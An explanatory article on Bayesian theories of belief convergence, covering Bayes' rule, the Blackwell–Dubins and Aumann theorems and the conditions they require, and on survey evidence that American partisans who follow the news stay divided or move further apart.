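# Why political opinions stay divided when everyone follows the news: the puzzle for Bayesian convergence

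## Beliefs, evidence and kinds of disagreement

Bayesian convergence is the idea that people who learn from the same evidence should, given enough of it, end up with the same opinions. It comes from a theory of rational belief named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British cleric. The theory treats a belief as a probability, and learning as revising that probability based on new evidence. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use the theory as a standard for good reasoning, and often as a first model of how people actually learn.

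Election results, unemployment figures, court rulings and wars reach nearly everyone who follows the news, whichever party they support, so opposing camps have decades of reported events in common. Theorems of probability theory give conditions under which that much shared evidence must bring opinions together, yet the camps stay divided, even on questions of fact. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, asks why people who receive the same information form polarised opinions and why abundant public information does not end the disagreement. The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe an "optimistic thesis about learning", according to which rational people who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements. They think the thesis is false, but also that without something like it, much of what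 people do in activism, argument and mediation would be hard to explain except cynically.

### Probability as degree of belief

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree, whereas in ordinary speech a person either believes a claim or doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an academic who is fairly confident of staying alive until the next conference and less confident that the talk there will go well. Bayesians represent the strength of each belief with a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means certainty that the claim is false and 1 means certainty that it is true. Someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a degree of belief of 0.8 in it.

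One traditional way to put a number on someone's degree of belief is through betting. A person with a degree of belief of 0.8 in a claim should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Betting also supplies an argument for making degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone holds 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, which add up to more than 1. That person will pay $75 for a ticket on the claim and $30 for a ticket on its denial. Exactly one ticket pays out $100, so the buyer loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. The link between belief and betting is loose, because people who hate gambling may turn down a bet they think is good. The numbers are also more precise than the beliefs they represent, since hardly anyone could say whether their confidence in some claim about the economy is 0.7 or 0.75.

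### How one report changes one belief

Suppose Ann doubts that a new policing scheme has reduced burglary in her city. Before she sees any figures, she gives the claim a probability of 0.20, which is her *prior*. A newspaper then reports that burglaries fell last year. Her probability after taking in the report is her *posterior*, and Bayes' rule determines what it should be.

Applying the rule requires knowing how well each possibility predicts the report. The *likelihood* of a piece of evidence under a hypothesis is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. In everyday English, "likelihood" can also mean the probability of the hypothesis, which may be very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with US deaths in 2000. About 57% of the Americans who died that year were 75 or older, while about 8% of Americans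 aged 75 or older died. The first number is the probability of being old given death, and the second is the probability of death given old age.

Suppose burglaries had a 0.6 chance of falling if the scheme works and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. Dividing the first number by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*. Here it is 2, so a fall in burglaries is twice as likely if the scheme works as if it doesn't.

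Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has 7 chances in 12. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E, the rule is:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Ann's prior probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives odds of 1 to 2, so her probability rises to 0.33.

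Counting gives the same answer. Imagine 100 cities that look to Ann just like hers. The scheme works in 20 of them and fails in 80. Burglaries fall in 12 of the 20 and in 24 of the 80, so they fall in 36 cities altogether. The scheme works in 12 of those 36.

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects how far Ann's probability moves, so she would have ended with the same probability if they had been 0.06 and 0.03. The psychologists Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) point out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that the ratio also determines the direction of the change. The probability rises if the ratio is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1. Even a dramatic report is therefore not evidence if it was equally probable whether the claim was true or false.

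Ann has done everything right, and she still thinks the scheme probably doesn't work. A person can give a report its full weight and still doubt what it supports, though someone who believes in the scheme might mistake that doubt for stubbornness. We can therefore learn little about how well people read the news from a single look at what they believe afterwards.

Disagreements are much easier to resolve when people agree on the likelihoods. Scientists often design experiments to make this possible, so that any remaining dispute about what a result means comes from different priors. This is rarely possible with news. For example, nobody can look up how probable last year's burglary figures would have been if the scheme were useless.

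### Facts and values

The claims discussed so far are either true or false, but much political argument is about preferences, meaning what people like and dislike. The political scientists Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, define beliefs as assessments of how likely factual statements are to be true, such as that cigarettes cause cancer, that Sunday will be sunny, or that a legislator trades votes for campaign contributions. Survey questions often mix beliefs with preferences. When a pollster asks which party is best able to manage the economy, one voter may be thinking of unemployment and another of interest rates, so they could name different parties even if they agreed on every forecast of what each party would do.

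Gerber and Green illustrate the point with lunch in a college dormitory. Half the students like Mexican food and half don't, so when the kitchen serves tacos, the reviews are mixed. These reviews don't show that some students misperceive the food, because their tastes differ. To test their perception, one could have a gourmet chef make the tacos and see how the ratings change. Likewise, each party's supporters usually think their own candidate won the debate, but this is poor evidence of distorted perception because the two groups want different things from a candidate.

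Different values can even move people's opinions in opposite directions. In another of Gerber and Green's examples, voters see two studies of capital punishment, one showing that it strongly deters murder and the other that courts sometimes send innocent people to their deaths. A voter whose priority is fewer murders becomes more favourable to the death penalty, while one who is horrified by wrongful executions becomes less so. Both may have started with the same probabilities and updated them correctly, say from 0.5 to 0.8 on deterrence and from 0.5 to 0.9 on wrongful executions. In that case they never disagree about the facts, but a pollster who asks only whether they support the death penalty will find that their opinions moved apart after they read the same research.

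The convergence argument applies only to beliefs. Bayes' rule updates probabilities and has no term for how much somebody cares about an outcome. If one voter cares about equity and another about efficiency, they may disagree about privatisation for the rest of their lives, which is consistent with the argument. A lasting disagreement over whether privatisation raised prices, after plenty of shared evidence, would count against it.

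The line is hard to draw because most opinions on policy mix factual beliefs with values. A person may favour the death penalty only because they believe it deters crime, and evidence on deterrence should then affect their support. Theorists sometimes combine the two deliberately. In *Bayesian Polarization*, the economist Danenberg (2025) interprets a model's unknown "state" as the best combination of policies, and gives people probabilities for what it is. That makes sense for voters who agree on what the policies are for. Voters who disagree about this mean different things by "the best policy", so there is no single truth for their opinions to approach.

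### What "polarisation" can mean

Even with values set aside, opinions can differ in several ways, and writers have called most of them "polarisation". Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues complain in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* that the word's meaning has often been unclear. Danenberg attributes much of the apparent conflict over whether rational people can polarise to researchers defining the word differently. Four narrower terms avoid most of the confusion. In the examples, Ann and a second person, Ben, each assign a probability to the same claim and see the same reports.

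*Persistent disagreement* is a difference that does not vanish however much shared evidence arrives.

- Ann: 0.20, 0.32, 0.38, 0.40, and 0.40 ever after
- Ben: 0.80, 0.68, 0.62, 0.60, and 0.60 ever after

The gap here shrinks from 60 points to 20 and then stops shrinking. If the gap had halved with every report, it would have approached zero, which is what *convergence* means. An observer could hardly have told the two cases apart after one or two reports, because persistence shows only in the long run. A large gap today may therefore be permanent, or it may be slowly closing.

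A *widening gap* is growth in the distance between two opinions, even if both move the same way.

- Ann: from 0.10 to 0.25
- Ben: from 0.50 to 0.75

Ann and Ben both applied a likelihood ratio of 3 to the same report, and both now think the claim more probable. The gap between their probabilities grew from 40 percentage points to 50, but Ben's odds are still nine times Ann's. People who agree completely about the strength of a piece of evidence can therefore seem to drift apart because of the scale used to measure their beliefs.

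*Divergence* is a stronger kind of disagreement, in which two opinions move in opposite directions, away from each other, after the same evidence. Gelpí and colleagues give figures for two ideal Bayesian learners who must work out which of two types of disease a patient has. The learners start from different base rates and see the same pair of test results. Their probabilities for one of the types change as follows.

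- First learner: from 0.35 to 0.17
- Second learner: from 0.65 to 0.83

Under Nielsen and Stewart's formal definition, evidence E drives two people apart over a claim A when P₁(A | E) < P₁(A) ≤ P₂(A) < P₂(A | E). The two must move away from each other. If Ann goes from 0.20 to 0.30 while Ben goes from 0.80 to 0.70, they move in opposite directions but towards each other, so they don't meet this definition. Jern and colleagues call both cases "contrary updating" and use "parallel updating" only for pairs who move the same way.

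The likelihood ratio determines whether a person's belief rises or falls, so two Bayesians can diverge only if the same report has a ratio above 1 for one and below 1 for the other. Two people who share a likelihood ratio cannot diverge, though the gap between their beliefs can widen as both move in the same direction.

Whether two people's opinions diverge can also depend on which question they are asked. Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts and an election with four candidates, 1 and 2 from one party and 3 and 4 from its rival. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. Then they learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert, who had thought candidate 1 weaker than candidate 2, lowers the first party's chance to 1/3, while the second, who had thought candidate 1 stronger, raises it to 2/3. They now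 disagree more about which party will win. But by a broader measure, the largest difference between their probabilities on any question about the outcome, their disagreement has not changed. It was 1/3 before the primaries, on whether candidate 1 would win, and it is still 1/3 afterwards.

*Issue alignment* is a growing correlation across a population between people's opinions on separate issues. Among 100 people, for example, opinions on a factual claim about immigration and wages might become more correlated with opinions on one about taxes and growth.

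- Before: 25 people accept both claims, 25 accept neither, 50 accept exactly one (correlation 0)
- After: 40 people accept both claims, 40 accept neither, 20 accept exactly one (correlation 0.6)

Half the population accepts each claim throughout, so an analyst who tracked each issue separately would see no change. Danenberg gives the example of American legislators, whose positions on economics and civil rights in the 1960s were much more weakly correlated than their positions on economics and affirmative action in the 1990s. The forum post *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* treats such correlations as a further puzzle, stranger than two people going over all the arguments on a question and still disagreeing. Someone's answer to one question allows a good guess at their answer to an unrelated one, before any argument about the second has begun.

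None of the four terms describes how people feel about each other. Political scientists call hostility between political camps *affective polarisation*, which *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) defines as dislike of members of the opposite political group. In that paper's model, average animosity rises when opinions spread further apart around the boundary between two groups, but it can also rise without that spread. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, quotes the political scientist Shanto Iyengar and coauthors, who hold that hostility is largely distinct from the ideological divide and does not require extreme opinions on the issues. Researchers often measure only one of the two. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), for example, compares political attitudes across 155 countries but does not measure hostility. An increase in dislike between supporters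 of two parties does not by itself show that their probabilities for any factual claim have changed.

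## Why shared evidence should produce agreement

Suppose Ann gives a claim a probability of 0.1 and Ben gives it 0.9. They read the same reports and agree that a favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 2 and an unfavourable one has a ratio of 1/2. A favourable report and an unfavourable one cancel out, so only the net number of favourable reports matters. A net total of ten favourable reports multiplies both people's odds by 2¹⁰, which is 1,024. Ben's odds go from 9 to 9,216, and Ann's go from 1/9 to about 114.

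| Net favourable reports | Ann's probability | Ben's probability | Gap | Ben's odds divided by Ann's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 81 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.947 | 0.766 | 81 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.986 | 0.516 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.780 | 0.997 | 0.216 | 81 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.9999 | 0.009 | 81 |

Ben's odds stay 81 times Ann's because each report multiplies both by the same number. Measured by that ratio, they disagree as much as they did at the start. But odds of 114 to 1 and 9,216 to 1 both mean near-certainty, so the gap between their probabilities falls from 80 percentage points to less than one. Neither has listened to the other or conceded anything. If the ten net reports had gone against the claim, both probabilities would have ended near zero.

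### Why evidence piles up on the true side

The example assumes that the reports end up mostly on one side. This needs an argument, because news about a true claim is usually mixed. The statistician Leonard Savage gave one in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). He considers a person who has a list of rival hypotheses, exactly one of them true, and makes a long series of observations. Under any one hypothesis, the observations are independent and have the same probabilities throughout.

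The likelihood ratio for the whole series is the product of the ratios for the single observations. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If hypothesis H₁ is true, the average amount that one observation adds to the sum, in favour of H₁ over a rival H₂, is

I = Σ P(x | H₁) × log [P(x | H₁) / P(x | H₂)]

where Σ adds up the terms for every possible observation x. Savage proves that I is greater than zero unless the two hypotheses give every observation the same probability. After n observations the sum is therefore close to n × I, by the law of large numbers, and the likelihood ratio grows roughly like e to the power nI. It eventually passes any number one cares to name.

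In Ann and Ben's case, suppose two-thirds of reports are favourable if the claim is true and one-third if it is false, which gives the ratios of 2 and 1/2. If the claim is true, every three reports add one net favourable report on average, so it takes about thirty reports to reach a net ten. There is still about a 4% chance that favourable reports will not outnumber unfavourable ones after thirty, but this chance shrinks as more reports arrive.

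Savage concludes that a person with plenty of relevant data is "almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth". If Ann and Ben both become convinced of the truth, they agree with each other. The argument has two exceptions. Observations are useless if they are equally probable under both hypotheses, and a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, since multiplying zero by a likelihood ratio gives zero.

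The mathematician Joseph Doob had already proved a much more general result in 1949. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, set out a version that Doob published in 1953. The observations no longer have to be independent or follow the same probabilities throughout. The hypothesis H can be any claim whose truth an endless sequence of observations would settle. As the observations x₁, x₂ and so on come in, the person's probability for H approaches 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false, except on a set of sequences that the person gave a total probability of zero at the start:

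P( P(H | x₁, …, xₙ) approaches the truth value of H ) = 1

Doob's theorem applies only when the observations would settle the claim. Danenberg points out that beliefs may never converge on the truth if some false alternative gives every possible observation the same probability as the truth does. Suppose one theory is that the policing scheme reduced burglary, another is that burglary was falling anyway, and both predict the same figures for every future year. No amount of data could then show which theory is true. This is called an *identification failure*.

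### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Savage and Doob each studied how a single person's beliefs approach the truth. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins compared two people's beliefs directly. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes their theorem: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

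The precise version of "not too opinionated" is *absolute continuity*. Ann's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's if she gives zero probability to everything he does. The condition has little to do with how far apart two people seem. As Nielsen and Stewart point out, it can hold when one person gives an event 0.99 and the other 0.01, but fails if one gives it 0.000001 and the other zero. It can also hold in one direction only, since Ann may rule out things that Ben thinks possible.

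The theorem measures disagreement in the broader way used for the two polling experts, by the largest gap on any question. This is the *total variation distance*. With P for Ann's probabilities, Q for Ben's, and Eₙ for everything both have observed by stage n, it is the largest gap on any event A:

dₙ = the largest value of | P(A | Eₙ) − Q(A | Eₙ) |

A distance of 0 means they agree about everything, and a distance of 1 means one of them is certain of something the other thinks impossible. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if Ann's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's, and he can learn from anything she can, then she gives probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero (mathematicians say it does so *almost surely*). For Ben to be equally confident, the condition must hold in the other direction too.

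This is a very strong form of agreement, because it covers everything that could happen in the whole future of the sequence. Once the distance falls to 0.01, Ann's and Ben's probabilities for any event in that future differ by at most one percentage point, even for a complicated event such as unemployment going above 10% at least twice in the next forty years.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the full proof, which tracks the ratio of the probabilities that Ann's and Ben's priors gave to the data so far. If Ann and Ben kept making different predictions, new data would keep favouring one of them and the ratio would keep moving. Blackwell and Dubins's condition makes the ratio settle to a fixed positive number. Once it has settled, new data no longer favour either person, so their predictions must have become almost the same.

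QuantEcon's lecture also has a worked example with a coin of unknown bias. A sceptic initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 on the next flip, and an optimist gives it 0.89. Both consider every bias possible. The coin's true probability of heads is 0.65. After 600 flips, about 64% of them heads, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. The total variation distance, which is the largest gap between their probabilities for any event, has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, so they still differ by 23 points on some questions about the coin's long-run behaviour. The observed flips were about 59 times as probable under the optimist's prior as under the sceptic's, and this ratio will eventually settle at about 76.

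Absolute continuity can fail even when nobody has ruled out anything they could ever observe. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and Ben is certain that it is fair. Both give every possible finite run of flips some positive probability. But Ann gives probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being two-thirds, while Ben gives it probability 0. The distance between them stays at 1 however many flips they see, because the flips don't change what either believes about the coin. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe absolute continuity as agreement on what events are possible, and "events" has to include long-run averages.

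Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. Nielsen and Stewart's Consensus-or-Polarization Law covers pairs who meet a weaker version of it. Pomatto and colleagues also explain that Q can be the process that really generates the data, rather than another person's opinion. In that case, the theorem shows that Ann's predictions eventually become accurate.

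The theorem also assumes countable additivity, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage's theory of rational belief does not require this. Pomatto and colleagues show that two people can therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms, start with compatible opinions, and still disagree for ever.

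A more important limitation for politics is that the theorem only covers predictions of observations. Ann and Ben may come to make the same predictions about every burglary figure the police will ever publish. They can still disagree about whether the scheme caused the fall in burglaries if no published figure bears on the cause.

### A single report on a single question

The theorems of Savage, Doob, and Blackwell and Dubins concern the long run and don't cover the effect of a single report. When a claim is either true or false, two Bayesians who share a likelihood ratio always move in the same direction. *Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) extends this result to questions whose answers lie along a scale, such as whether the policing scheme cut burglary by 0%, 10% or 20%.

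Ben's beliefs are higher than Ann's if, for every point on the scale, he gives at least as much probability as she does to the answer being above that point. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Baliga and colleagues call it polarisation when Ben's beliefs start higher than Ann's and a report then moves his up and hers down, which is divergence in the sense used so far. They prove that this cannot happen when both people use Bayes' rule, consider the same answers possible, and agree on how probable the report is under each answer.

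The proof starts with the lowest and highest answers on the scale. Bayes' rule raises a person's probability for an answer if the report was more probable under that answer than the person expected overall, and lowers it if the report was less probable. Suppose Ann's beliefs move down. Her probability for the lowest answer cannot have fallen, and her probability for the highest cannot have risen, so the report must be at least as probable under the lowest answer as under the highest. If Ben's beliefs move up, the report must be at least as probable under the highest answer as under the lowest. Since they share the same likelihoods, both can hold only if the report is equally probable under the two answers and exactly as probable as each of them expected, which means neither person's probability for either answer has changed. Repeating the argument for each next answer up the scale shows that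 their other probabilities have not changed either.

The result depends on this strict definition. Suppose a report shows that schemes like this one tend to work well or not at all, so that the report's likelihood is 0.6 if the true effect is 0% or 20%, but 0.1 if it is 10%.

| | 0% | 10% | 20% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann before | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 6% |
| Ann after | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 4% |
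| Ben before | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 14% |
| Ben after | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 16% |

Ann's average estimate falls and Ben's rises, although they agree completely about the report. The theorem still holds because Ann has also become more confident that the effect is 20%, so her beliefs as a whole have not moved down. A pollster who asked each of them for a single best estimate would record only the divergence. According to Baliga and colleagues, some earlier examples of supposed Bayesian polarisation were cases like this, in which averages or medians moved apart.

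The result also applies to more than one report, because, as Nielsen and Stewart observe, learning a finite string of evidence is mathematically the same as learning one large piece of it. A whole year of news cannot make Ann and Ben diverge on a question like this if they agree on how probable that news was under each answer. Danenberg notes that the proof covers a finite set of answers on a single scale, and that whether it extends to a continuous range of answers is an open question. Baliga and colleagues use the theorem as a benchmark, then show that people who dislike being unsure of the probabilities can diverge after the same report, but such people are no longer following Bayes' rule.

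### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a different and better-known theorem about agreement, that two Bayesians with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for a claim are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence and have not shown it to each other. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

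A small example shows why the "and so on" is needed. Someone draws one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. The card is the 1. Ann learns only that it is a 1 or a 2, so her probability for the claim is 1/2. Ben learns only that it is not the 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but they still disagree because these probabilities are not common knowledge. Ben thinks the card could be the 3. In that case Ann would have learned only that it was a 3 or a 4, and she would not know whether Ben's probability was 1/3 or 1.

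Ann and Ben can resolve their disagreement by telling each other only their probabilities. Ben announces 1/3, which makes it public that the card is not the 4. Ann then announces that she is still at 1/2. If the card had been the 3, she would now have known it and dropped to zero, so Ben can rule out the 3 and move to 1/2 too. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges always end in agreement when the number of possibilities is finite.

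As QuantEcon notes, Aumann's theorem is about people with a common prior and private information, whereas Blackwell and Dubins's is about people with different priors and common information. In Aumann's setting, another person's opinion is evidence because it reveals something about what that person has seen. Ann and Ben, at 0.1 and 0.9, had seen the same reports, so Ann would have learned from Ben's opinion only that he started with a different prior.

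Aumann's theorem is less useful for explaining disagreement between partisans because it does not apply to people with different priors, however long they talk. Hardly anyone would assume that a committed socialist and a committed libertarian started with the same prior about taxation. Supporters of rival parties know one another's opinions very well and have had years to exchange them. If they also shared a prior and trusted each other to report honest, correctly updated probabilities, they could not still disagree. The other theorems were meant for people with different priors, so they give a stronger reason to expect convergence in politics.

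### What the theorems leave open

None of the long-run theorems gives a rate of convergence. In the coin example, the total variation distance after n flips is roughly 5.85 divided by the square root of n. Halving it takes four times as many flips, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000.

The strength of each report matters just as much. When each report had a likelihood ratio of 2 or 1/2, thirty reports were enough, on average, to bring Ann and Ben within a percentage point of each other. If the ratios were 1.05 and 1/1.05, the same result would require 142 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones. Favourable reports would be only slightly more common, so reaching that surplus would take about 5,800 reports. At one report a day, Ann and Ben would take a month to agree in the first case and sixteen years in the second. Much political news is probably closer to the second case.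 For example, one month's jobs figures are only slightly more probable under one theory of economic policy than under another.

The gap between two people can also widen over several reports before it closes. Suppose Ann starts at 0.001 and Ben at 0.5. After five net reports, Ben is at 0.97 but Ann is only at 0.03, so the gap has grown from 50 points to 94. After ten, it is about 49 points, and after fifteen it is 3. A few years of growing disagreement therefore do not refute the convergence argument.

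A deeper limitation is that the probability in "with probability 1" is the learner's own. Savage recognised this, and wrote that the person not only approaches the truth but "himself knows this to be the case". Nielsen and Stewart quote the philosopher Clark Glymour, who objected in 1980 that the theorem does not show that a rational Bayesian will reach the truth and "only tells us that rational Bayesians are certain that he will". The philosopher John Earman complained in 1992 that "almost surely", which means the same as "with probability 1", can be used to hide unpleasant facts.

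Gong and colleagues give an example of what may be overlooked. Many ordinary priors assign probability 1 from the start to the claim that a coin's share of heads will eventually settle down to some fixed value. If the share swings back and forth forever, the claim is false, but no finite run of flips will lower the confidence of someone with such a prior. To that person, this feels exactly like being certain of something true. Two people with such priors would agree on the false claim throughout.

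The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover even the coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic and the optimist both spread their probability smoothly over all possible biases, so each gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads being exactly 0.65. Their beliefs still converge, but the proof requires a different theorem.

The philosopher Gordon Belot went further in 2013 and accused Bayesians of a kind of arrogance. He argued that they must give zero probability to their own failure, even when the sequences on which they would fail are typical by one mathematical standard. Some philosophers have replied that a Bayesian can give failure a positive probability by abandoning countable additivity. Gong and colleagues doubt that this helps, because in the cases they examine, the person still becomes certain whatever they observe, and acts on that certainty as if failure had been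 impossible.

These objections weaken the theorems as a defence of Bayesian reasoning, but they do less to explain political disagreement. A sequence that both people consider practically impossible is a poor explanation for something as common as Democrats and Republicans disagreeing about crime. More plausibly, voters do not meet the argument's conditions.

### The conditions

When partisans with plenty of news go on disagreeing about a fact, at least one of six conditions has probably failed.

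1. People give sincere answers about facts. The theorems are about probabilities, whereas a survey records what respondents choose to tell an interviewer, and that may reflect their values or their loyalty to a party.
2. Enough evidence arrives on a fixed question. Old evidence loses its relevance if the question changes, as "Is crime rising?" does every year, and evidence that is equally probable under both answers never settles anything.
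3. Nobody has ruled out the truth in advance. Someone who starts at 0.001 can catch up after enough reports, but someone who starts at zero cannot.
4. People agree on what the evidence means. Ann and Ben multiplied their odds by the same number after every report. If Ben thought that the newspaper made up its figures, the same report could leave his odds unchanged or even lower them.
5. People see the same evidence. If favourable reports reach Ben and unfavourable ones reach Ann, correct updating will drive them apart.
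6. People update correctly. They must multiply by the right likelihood ratio, count each piece of evidence once, and not forget it afterwards.

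## What surveys show about partisans who follow the news

In a Pew Research Center survey of 9,482 American adults in March 2025, 80% said that Republican and Democratic voters disagree about policies and also cannot agree on basic facts about important issues, while 18% said that they can agree on basic facts (Shearer, 2025, *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts*). Democrats (83%) and Republicans (79%) gave nearly the same answer. Opinion has hardly changed since 2016, when 81% said this about Trump and Clinton supporters.

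Pew then asked the people who saw a disagreement over facts about two possible reasons for it. Of these people, 67% said a major reason was that partisans interpret the same information differently, 53% said a major reason was that they get different information, and 40% said both. The first two figures are about 54% and 42% of all adults. (Danenberg mistakenly cites the 67% as a share of all Americans.) The two reasons correspond to failures of two conditions for convergence, that people agree on what evidence means and that they see the same evidence.

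These answers are only impressions of what other voters think. To find out whether the parties really disagree, researchers have to ask their supporters about the issues directly.

### Twenty years of party gaps

Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* compares the two parties' supporters, including independents who lean towards either party, on 24 issues in about 2003, 2013 and 2023. Over the two decades, the gap between the parties stayed about the same or grew on every issue, though their average opinions moved in several ways.

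| How the parties moved | Examples |
|---|---|
| In opposite directions | Whether to decrease immigration; worry about global warming; doctor-assisted suicide (since 2013) |
| One moved and the other hardly did | Legal abortion in all circumstances; foreign trade as an opportunity; whether immigration is good for the country |
| The same way, by different amounts | Marijuana legalisation; confidence in the police (since 2013); satisfaction with race relations (since 2013) |
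| The same way, by similar amounts | Same-sex marriage; sex outside marriage; divorce |

Immigration is the clearest case of the parties diverging. In 2003 they were 11 percentage points apart on whether to decrease immigration, and by 2023 they were 40 points apart, according to Axios' *America's deepest partisan divides are getting deeper* (2023). Both parties became much more supportive of same-sex marriage, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

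Most of Gallup's questions ask what people want or approve of, so the convergence argument doesn't apply to them. The clearest exception among the 24 issues, and the hardest to reconcile with the argument, is whether human activity is the main cause of global warming. National Review reported that the partisan gap on that question grew by 33 points. Evidence for human-caused warming accumulated throughout the period, yet between 2003 and 2013 Republicans became less likely to accept it, while Democrats became more likely to.

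The gap grew most on whether the federal government has too much power, from almost nothing to 50 points. Some of this increase may reflect who was in power, since a Republican was president in 2003 and a Democrat in 2013 and 2023. Gallup notes that people are generally more positive about the state of the country when their own party holds the White House.

So far in Donald Trump's second term, an average of 54% of Republicans have rated national conditions positively across Gallup's measures, according to *Democrats outlook hits record low under Trump* (2026). Republicans have averaged above 50% under every Republican president this century, while Democrats' ratings under Democratic presidents peaked at 50%, in Barack Obama's second term.

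In 2026, 52% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats were satisfied with the system of government, according to the University of Maryland's *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government, quality of life*. A Brookings piece with the same title describes this 40-point gap as a record. The partisan gap in presidential approval is close to the largest possible. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 93% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats approved of Trump, according to TheBlaze's *Gallup poll captures damning snapshot of the extremity of Democratic resentment*. Joe Biden's lowest approval rating among Republicans was 2%, according to Mahoning Matters.

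These are enormous gaps, but questions about approval and satisfaction are weak evidence of disagreement about facts.

Britain has a similar divide that does not follow party lines. After the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the political scientists Miriam Sorace and Sara Hobolt found that Leave and Remain supporters disagreed about how the national economy was doing.

### How much news people take in

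The puzzle about convergence assumes that partisans see a great deal of evidence, but many people do not. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, surveyed about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories for its 2026 *Digital News Report*. It found that 42% sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. The figure was at least 60% in Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey. The share of people who are very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026.

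The institute also groups people by how often they follow the news and how interested they are in it. "News lovers" made up 22% of respondents in 2026, down from 29% in 2021, while "casual users" rose from 16% to 25%. The rest are "daily briefers", who fall between the two.

People who sometimes avoid the news can still see it. In Norway, avoidance rose by 9 points in a year when a crisis over Greenland and two royal scandals dominated the coverage, and some people had probably grown tired of these stories. Daily use is still common. In 2025, 87% of people aged 55 and over used news every day, compared with 64% of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Reuters Institute.

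Continuing disagreement among people who pay little attention to the news is not very puzzling. If each report is weak evidence, two people may need thousands of reports to reach similar opinions, and someone who reads a few headlines a week may never see that many. People who follow politics closely are a better test of the convergence argument. If they all learn from the same evidence, their opinions should be closer together than other people's.

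### Why attentive partisans are further apart

In surveys of American opinion, partisans who follow the news are usually further apart than those who follow it less. Burden and Hillygus (2009), in *Opinion Formation, Polarization, and Presidential Reelection*, studied six presidents from Richard Nixon to George W. Bush. They compared each president's ratings at his first election with his ratings when he ran again four years later. The ratings came from the American National Election Studies, in which people rate politicians on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

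On average, ratings from a president's own party rose from 76 to 79 degrees over the four years, while ratings from the other party fell from 46 to 41. For the four presidents who won re-election, each side moved by 7 degrees or more. The gap between the two parties' ratings of Bill Clinton grew from 33 to 44 degrees. For George W. Bush, it reached 52, the widest in the series.

The change was greatest among the people who knew most about politics, as judged by the survey's interviewers. In 1980 the least aware Republicans rated Ronald Reagan 28 degrees higher than the least aware Democrats did, and by 1984 the gap had grown to 32. Among the most aware, it grew from 42 degrees to 52. Jimmy Carter and George H. W. Bush, who both lost re-election, were exceptions.

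The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller writes that "every opinion is a marriage of information and predisposition" (quoted in Burden and Hillygus). A political message affects someone's opinion only if the person both receives and accepts it. Attentive people receive more messages of every kind, but they also know more about which side each message comes from, so they are better at rejecting the ones that conflict with their loyalties.

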